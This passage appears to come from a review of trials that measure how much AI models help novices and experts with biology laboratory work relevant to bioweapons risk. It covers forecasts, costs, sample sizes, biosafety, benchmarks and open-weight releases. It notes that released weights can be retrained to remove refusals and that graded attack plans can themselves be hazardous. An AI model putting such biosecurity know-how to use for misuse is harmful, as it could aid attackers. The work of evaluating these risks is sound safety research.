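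Researchers can also influence the result through their choice of obstacles. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest limiting time, withholding materials or mislabelling samples, so that people without AI would find the problems hard to diagnose. This would avoid the ceiling effect that spoiled some early pilots, but it could also lead researchers to choose obstacles because AI is good at solving them. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to start from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker and their resources, and to choose only obstacles that such an attacker would meet.

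METR says nobody yet knows whether hands-on trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since better tools and more experienced users could get more out of the same models.

### What forecasters expected

Hands-on trials would be less necessary if people could reliably predict laboratory results from written tests. To test how well people could predict the result of the 153-person trial, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The trial had already begun, but none of them knew the results.

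| | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences and ratios in the table come from the group medians, so individual forecasters may have expected different ones.

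The respondents overestimated success with AI by a factor of about five. METR's account links the surprise to models' high benchmark scores, from which most experts had inferred a greater risk. But part of the error was unrelated to AI, since the median respondent also expected nearly twice as many internet-only participants to succeed as actually did, and the median virologist expected more than four times as many. Many respondents evidently misjudged how hard the work would be for a beginner, perhaps because virologists rarely see beginners work without a teacher.

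The forecasts of how much AI would help, like the gain the researchers had planned for, look less wrong as ratios than as percentage-point differences. Even the superforecasters' 8 points lie outside the trial's confidence interval for the difference, but all the forecast ratios lie inside the interval for the risk ratio. The virologists were the furthest off on both success rates, yet their ratio of 1.3 was the closest to the result. It also matches the ratio of 1.32 (credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) that Hong and colleagues estimated for the three core tasks when they pooled all their data. With so few virologists, this may be luck, and none of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant.

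Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the results and surveyed 65 of them again. They asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six respondents lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

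The respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was then 0.7 percent, roughly double the original figure. They therefore treated even laboratory success as a loose surrogate for harm, since a fivefold difference in success rates only about doubled their estimate of the risk. The link would probably have looked stronger if the question had excluded accidents, many of which would have nothing to do with novices using AI.

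The median forecast was that 7 percent of the assisted arm would succeed in a real repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11 percent by 2030. The respondents made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that a new trial could find greater uplift. They had overestimated the 2025 models, but their forecasts for later models may be too low.

### Novices and experts

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a new model before novices do. If companies wait for a trial to show that novices succeed, they may discover the danger long after it has become serious. Past cases lend this objection some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded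 that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon, whatever their training, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs. That gives about 300 novices and an expected 0.2 experts who would make an attempt. AI would add 0.2 expected successful attacks if it raised the experts' chance of success from zero to 100%, and the same number if it raised the novices' chance by only about 0.07 percentage points.

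The figures are invented, and the assumption that intent is equally common in both groups may be wrong. But the calculation does show how much the result depends on novices' gain across everything an attack requires, which no trial can measure. Hong and colleagues could not rule out a gain of several percentage points on three harmless tasks, let alone a gain of less than a tenth of a point on a whole attack. If novices gain nothing because they always fail at some step, it does not matter how many of them there are.

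If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, expertise also matters less than the critics suppose. Novice trials also address a question companies have to answer, since Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training.

The trials do not settle whether experts or novices gain more. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the experts had a version that refused less. In the cyberattack trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Who gains more probably depends on how hard the task is, because experts have little room to improve on an easy task and novices may fail a very hard one even with help.

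METR thinks researchers should start piloting expert trials now, although these will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than novices, since one may have three years of experience and another twenty. A crossover design would help with this variation by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without, in random order. However, experts who use AI first may apply what they learn from it to the second task. For established procedures, the endpoint would probably have to be time saved, since most experts would succeed without AI.

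Anthropic's virology trial assessed protocols written by PhD biologists, while the large laboratory trial assessed hands-on work by novices. Neither can show whether a biologist who writes a better protocol with AI also does better in the laboratory.

### A trial that measures both

Researchers could test directly how well plans predict performance by measuring both in the same people. Each participant would write a protocol for a harmless procedure, and graders would count its critical failures without knowing who had used AI. Participants would then carry out their own protocols without seeing the graders' counts. They could revise their protocols and try again, and the researchers would keep every version.

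The trial would be more informative if it randomised AI access separately for planning and bench work. One group would have a model for both stages, one only for planning, one only at the bench, and one for neither. If people with AI only for planning wrote better protocols than those with no AI but succeeded no more often at the bench, the written endpoint would have failed as a surrogate for hands-on success. If people with AI only at the bench did much better than those with no AI, trials that score only written plans would not measure an important kind of uplift.

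Another group could receive a protocol that trained staff had already used successfully. The group's failure rate would show how much difficulty remains when the instructions are correct, which the cloning records could only suggest. Researchers might also let some participants start work without writing a plan, because writing one could itself improve their results.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 41 percent of assisted participants with a sound plan succeed, compared with 20 percent of internet-only participants with equally good plans. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 70 people with sound plans in each arm. If participants produced sound plans as often as the assisted arm produced workable designs in the cloning task (29 of 77), each arm would need about 190 people. Splitting AI access by stage would require more people.

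No published biology trial appears to have followed participants from a graded protocol to their own attempt at carrying it out. Among studies of written plans, AISI's comes closest, but it tested selected protocols in the laboratory to check its scoring rubric, not whether participants could carry them out. AISI scored protocols from 1 to 10, and any protocol scoring below 5 is missing at least one essential component. If AISI selected only high-scoring protocols, the tests could show that high scores are deserved, but not whether some low-scoring protocols would also have worked.

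Among the laboratory studies, Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to testing whether a plan predicts success, because they compared each participant's design with their result. But they took the design from the last attempt, after any revisions, and looked at only one decision. The same notebooks might support a fuller test without a new trial. Graders who did not know the outcomes could mark the earliest complete protocol from each participant in both arms, and researchers could then check how well those marks predicted who succeeded eight weeks later.

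## The costs and hazards of each design

A trial that tested whether plans predict performance would need about 190 people in each arm. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 participants in total, and METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people also worked on it full-time for over a year, although the laboratory work lasted only eight weeks. Much of the remaining time was spent designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

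### Money, staff and time

METR compares this with two well-known sets of biology questions for testing models. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial cost nearly five times as much as the first and about a third less than the second. This comparison favors the trial, because anyone can run a finished benchmark on a new model cheaply, while a new trial needs new participants. METR replies that much of a benchmark's value came from confirming that models did worse than experts. Most benchmarks can do this for only a few months before models overtake experts, which raises their cost per year of useful life.

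No comparable budget appears to be public for a written-plan trial, but participants' time gives a rough idea of the difference in scale.

| Trial | Endpoint | Participants | Time each | Total participant hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Virus protocol | 20 | 5 hours | 100 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Virus protocol | 18 | 16 hours | 288 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers | 100 | About 3 hours | About 300 |
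| RAND, 2024 | Attack plan | 36 | Up to 80 hours | Up to 2,880 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory tasks | 153 | About 148 hours | About 22,600 |

Even at five times the hourly pay, RAND's participants would have cost less than those in the laboratory trial, which also required spending on materials, equipment and safety staff. However, expert participants cost more per hour than novices, and written plans also need expert graders.

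According to METR, skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can run the operations of a large trial. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials themselves. Luca Righetti, who wrote METR's article, helped lead the trial and so knows what slowed it down, though the article also advertises jobs at Active Site. For a small charity or a university group, raising $1.9 million could still be the main obstacle. The four core staff also had a lot of help. Hong and colleagues list 12 authors, a ten-member advisory board and a three-person committee that decided who had attended enough sessions, and they thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations.

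Trials that use written plans are also faster. Companies typically plan to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after its training ends. A trial in which participants write for 16 hours over three days might fit in that time, but an eight-week laboratory trial cannot. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

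The results still had some value despite the delay. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, whose estimates of outbreak risk fell within a notably narrower range after they learned the results. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for all of the narrowing.

### The price of detecting a doubling

In the laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2 percent, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

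n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.842 from the 80 percent power. Here that gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250.

The trial would need about 500 people, more than three times as many as Active Site had. By the same formula, the number needed would change with the task and the size of the effect.

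| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (core tasks) | 13.2%, a doubling | 250 |
| 6.6% (core tasks) | 19.8%, a tripling | 78 |
| 18.8% (planned for the core tasks) | 40.4% (planned) | 52 |
| 55.3% (cell culture) | 68.8%, as observed | 157 |
| 1% (an invented, very hard task) | 20% | 29 |

These are minimums; Fisher's exact test, which the 2025 trial used, would need about 280 people per arm to detect the doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated about 75 per arm from the planned rates, instead of 52, because they wanted 90 percent power. They suggest that future researchers run larger pilots to estimate the success rate more realistically, or give participants more time.

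If the 2025 trial's $1.9 million budget rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6.2 million. METR says most of the costs are fixed, which would make the increase smaller. However, its example is giving another model to existing participants, which is much cheaper than adding new ones. Each extra person needs pay, materials, bench space and supervision. At an assumed $20 an hour, pay alone would have come to about $450,000 in the 2025 trial, nearly a quarter of the budget. If between half and three-quarters of the budget was fixed, a trial with 500 people would cost about $3 million to $4 million.

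Laboratory space could be a tighter limit than money. Active Site split its participants between morning and afternoon sessions so that everyone would have a workstation. If the laboratory could take only 153 people per round, a study of 500 would need four eight-week rounds, and the AI models would change between rounds.

### Writing about a real threat

Participants in a written-plan trial handle nothing dangerous, so researchers can ask about a real pathogen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this kind that Reflection AI ran before releasing its Beam model. Twenty people with at most an undergraduate education, none of it in science or technology, had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3.

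Written plans become more hazardous as participants succeed, because a good plan is itself dangerous. A graded plan may be even more dangerous, since the graders' comments identify its mistakes. Participants also keep what they learned, even if researchers restrict who sees the plans.

A rubric can also be dangerous, because it lists what a working protocol must contain. Reflection's outside experts therefore left several key items out of theirs. This was a sensible precaution, but a participant could have earned full marks with a protocol that lacked something the experts considered essential. OpenAI's use of a different agent for each stage had a similar drawback, because nobody tested whether the stages would fit together.

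Both kinds of trial may involve giving people models without their usual safeguards. In Active Site's trial, 77 members of the public used such models for eight weeks, but only during scheduled sessions and on the study's own laptops and phones, while software recorded their activity. These records would have helped staff spot misuse, and Rodriguez and colleagues later used them to find the models' mistakes. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI gave such a model only to the expert participants, which made the students' results harder to interpret.

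### Putting novices in a laboratory

Hands-on trials can use a harmless product, but inexperienced people have to work with living cells, chemicals and unfamiliar machines. Laboratory biosafety levels run from 1, for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. Active Site ran its trial at levels 1 and 2. The human cells were in the second-lowest risk group, even though they had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and virus were in the lowest.

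Participants did safety training online and in person before starting, and Active Site says that trained safety officers watched them continuously. A biosafety committee and an institutional review board, which protects research participants, approved the study. At Los Alamos, a human-subjects board reviewed the pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend such a review even where the law does not require it, because it helps establish that the research is legitimate.

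Under US federal rules, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research, which leaves the question of misuse largely to others. At Active Site, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

Some participants may also have learned useful skills from the trial. By the end, 95 people had learned to grow human cells, 26 could assemble both plasmids and 23 had produced enough of the harmless virus. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, these are the skills that matter. The added risk is still probably tiny, since universities teach these skills to far more people every year. The risk could grow if researchers ran many larger trials or chose tasks closer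 to an attack.

Screening could reduce this risk, but the eligibility rules that Hong and colleagues list cover only age, availability, English, inexperience and willingness to follow the study's rules, not a person's intentions. The Los Alamos researchers recruited employees of a national security laboratory, which makes it easier to know who is taking part, but these employees are less typical novices. Screening cannot make participants resemble attackers in motivation, because it should exclude anyone who shares an attacker's aims.

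An advantage of harmless tasks is that researchers can publish much more about them. Hong and colleagues describe each task and its standard for success in detail, and have released their analysis code and statistical plan, so outsiders can check the results or repeat the trial. Researchers who ask about a real threat often have to withhold details readers need to judge the grading.

### Choosing a task

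Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from the Los Alamos pilot that choosing the task is the main technical obstacle to a good hands-on trial. They propose five criteria for the choice, in order of importance.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe | No hazardous materials, and no likely mistake that could create any |
| Resolving | Almost nobody completes the task without AI |
| Representative | The task resembles something that the attacker in an explicit threat model would do |
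| Segmented | People who fail one part can still attempt the next |
| Objective | Results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement |

The sharpest conflict is between safety and representativeness. The more a task resembles part of an attack, the more harm a mistake could do and the more useful the training would be to an attacker. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider a task unsafe if its materials become hazardous when combined, even if the instructions never call for combining them. This strict standard is reasonable for beginners, who may do almost anything, but it rules out many of the procedures that matter most for security.

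A study that uses a safe virus as a proxy for dangerous ones is better suited to showing that a danger is still some way off than to showing that it has arrived. Active Site's virus is safe because it cannot reproduce unaided, but it is also generally easier to build than more dangerous viruses. A novice who succeeds with it might therefore fail with a harder one. Novices who cannot produce it in eight weeks, however, would be unlikely to produce a harder one in the same time with the same help.

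A representative task may also not be resolving. Growing cells is part of recovering a virus, but more than half of the participants in Active Site's internet-only arm managed it. A harder task would make uplift easier to detect. By the formula above, detecting a gain of 19 percentage points takes about 29 people per arm if 1 percent succeed without AI, and about 75 if 55 percent do. But researchers might learn less from the harder task about what an attacker needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take "an immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers.

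Segmentation makes a trial safer and more efficient, but less realistic. In Active Site's trial, only the 95 people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Giving everyone else ready-grown cells would have added as many as 58 people to the results for that stage, but it would also have removed a step that a real attacker could not skip.

Requiring objective measurements limits what researchers can study. A machine can measure how much virus a sample contains, but not whether the person who made it would have attracted a supplier's suspicion or given up without a supervised laboratory. A written plan can cover those parts of an attack, but scoring them depends on expert opinion. Written-plan trials are therefore more representative but less objective. They are also easy to divide into stages, because participants can write about a later stage even if they got an earlier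 one wrong.

### Sharing the cost between models

Nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release, so METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first. Each would cover several models, and companies would use the results to check the benchmarks they run on new models between trials. METR expects later trials to take less time to set up than the first. It also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers would keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

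Adding a model barely increases the size of a trial if participants can choose it from a list, as they did in Active Site's trial. But the result then applies to the whole list, and a company cannot tell whether its own model helped. To measure each model separately, researchers would need an arm for each. With 250 people per arm, testing three models against one shared internet-only arm would take 1,000 people, compared with 1,500 for three separate trials. The shared trial would still be more than six times the size of the 2025 trial.

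Checking benchmarks against laboratory results would also be slow. At two trials a year, ten trials would take five years, and by then the early ones would cover models and benchmarks that nobody used any more. This would still be better than relying on a single trial from 2025.

### Benchmarks built from laboratory work

A cheaper approach is to turn real laboratory problems into tests that models can take repeatedly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. According to OpenAI, benchmarks built around images selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work. Benchling, a laboratory software company, has built BenchBench-Protocol from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve protocols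 as an expert would. The benchmark is a response to what Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, calls the difference between "knowing biology and doing biology".

Such benchmarks should predict usefulness in a laboratory better than exam questions do. However, they start from data already collected and recorded, whereas a novice may not notice that a cell culture looks wrong, or may leave out the detail that would explain why. Novices' own records are a better source, and Active Site's trial produced tens of thousands of prompts. Researchers could put these prompts to each new model and have experts check the answers. But if a new model answers differently, the novice's next question would probably have been different too, and the old transcript does not contain it.

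A simulator can test a plan beyond the point where a transcript ends, and *BenchBench-Cloning* uses one to find the first error that would block the plan. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, wrote a working protocol in 135 of 500 attempts. Of its 365 failures, 246 came from designing the short pieces of DNA for the experiment, and only nine from a laboratory step. This suggests that researchers planning a cloning trial should look closely at participants' designs. The results provide little evidence about participants' technique, because a simulator doesn't reproduce mistakes made by hand.

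Safeguards can also distort these tests. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts, so its score partly reflects its willingness to answer. Laboratory-based benchmarks also need occasional new trials to confirm that a higher score still means people succeed more often.

### When a result comes too late

METR's schedule depends on companies being able to respond to a worrying result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards after release, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. But the company cannot take back advice that somebody has already received. METR warns that the schedule fails if the possible harm between trials is too great, the gap between them is too long, or the release is irreversible.

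Open-weight releases are irreversible because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Reflection released Beam this way on the basis of benchmarks, outside tests and its 20-person written-plan trial. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, so the results will come too late to affect Beam's release.

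The written-plan trial was weak evidence for such a decision. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only arm to measure uplift against, and if none of ten people does well with a model, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Participants with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and those with Beam 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Beam's lower average may also be partly due to refusals. In a separate test of dangerous biology requests, Beam refused about 65 percent and Kimi K3 no more than 36 percent, and Reflection describes no step to remove Beam's refusals for the trial.

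Reflection argued mainly that Beam adds little to what comparable open models already provide. That may be true, but the same reasoning could justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more helpful than the last. Comparing every new model with an internet-only arm would show the accumulated change.

METR recommends that companies develop safeguards for the models they control before a trial shows that they are needed, because building and testing safeguards can take months. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on adding safeguards after release, so if they want laboratory evidence to inform the release, they have to wait for a trial to finish. In the meantime, they could offer the model only through their own service.
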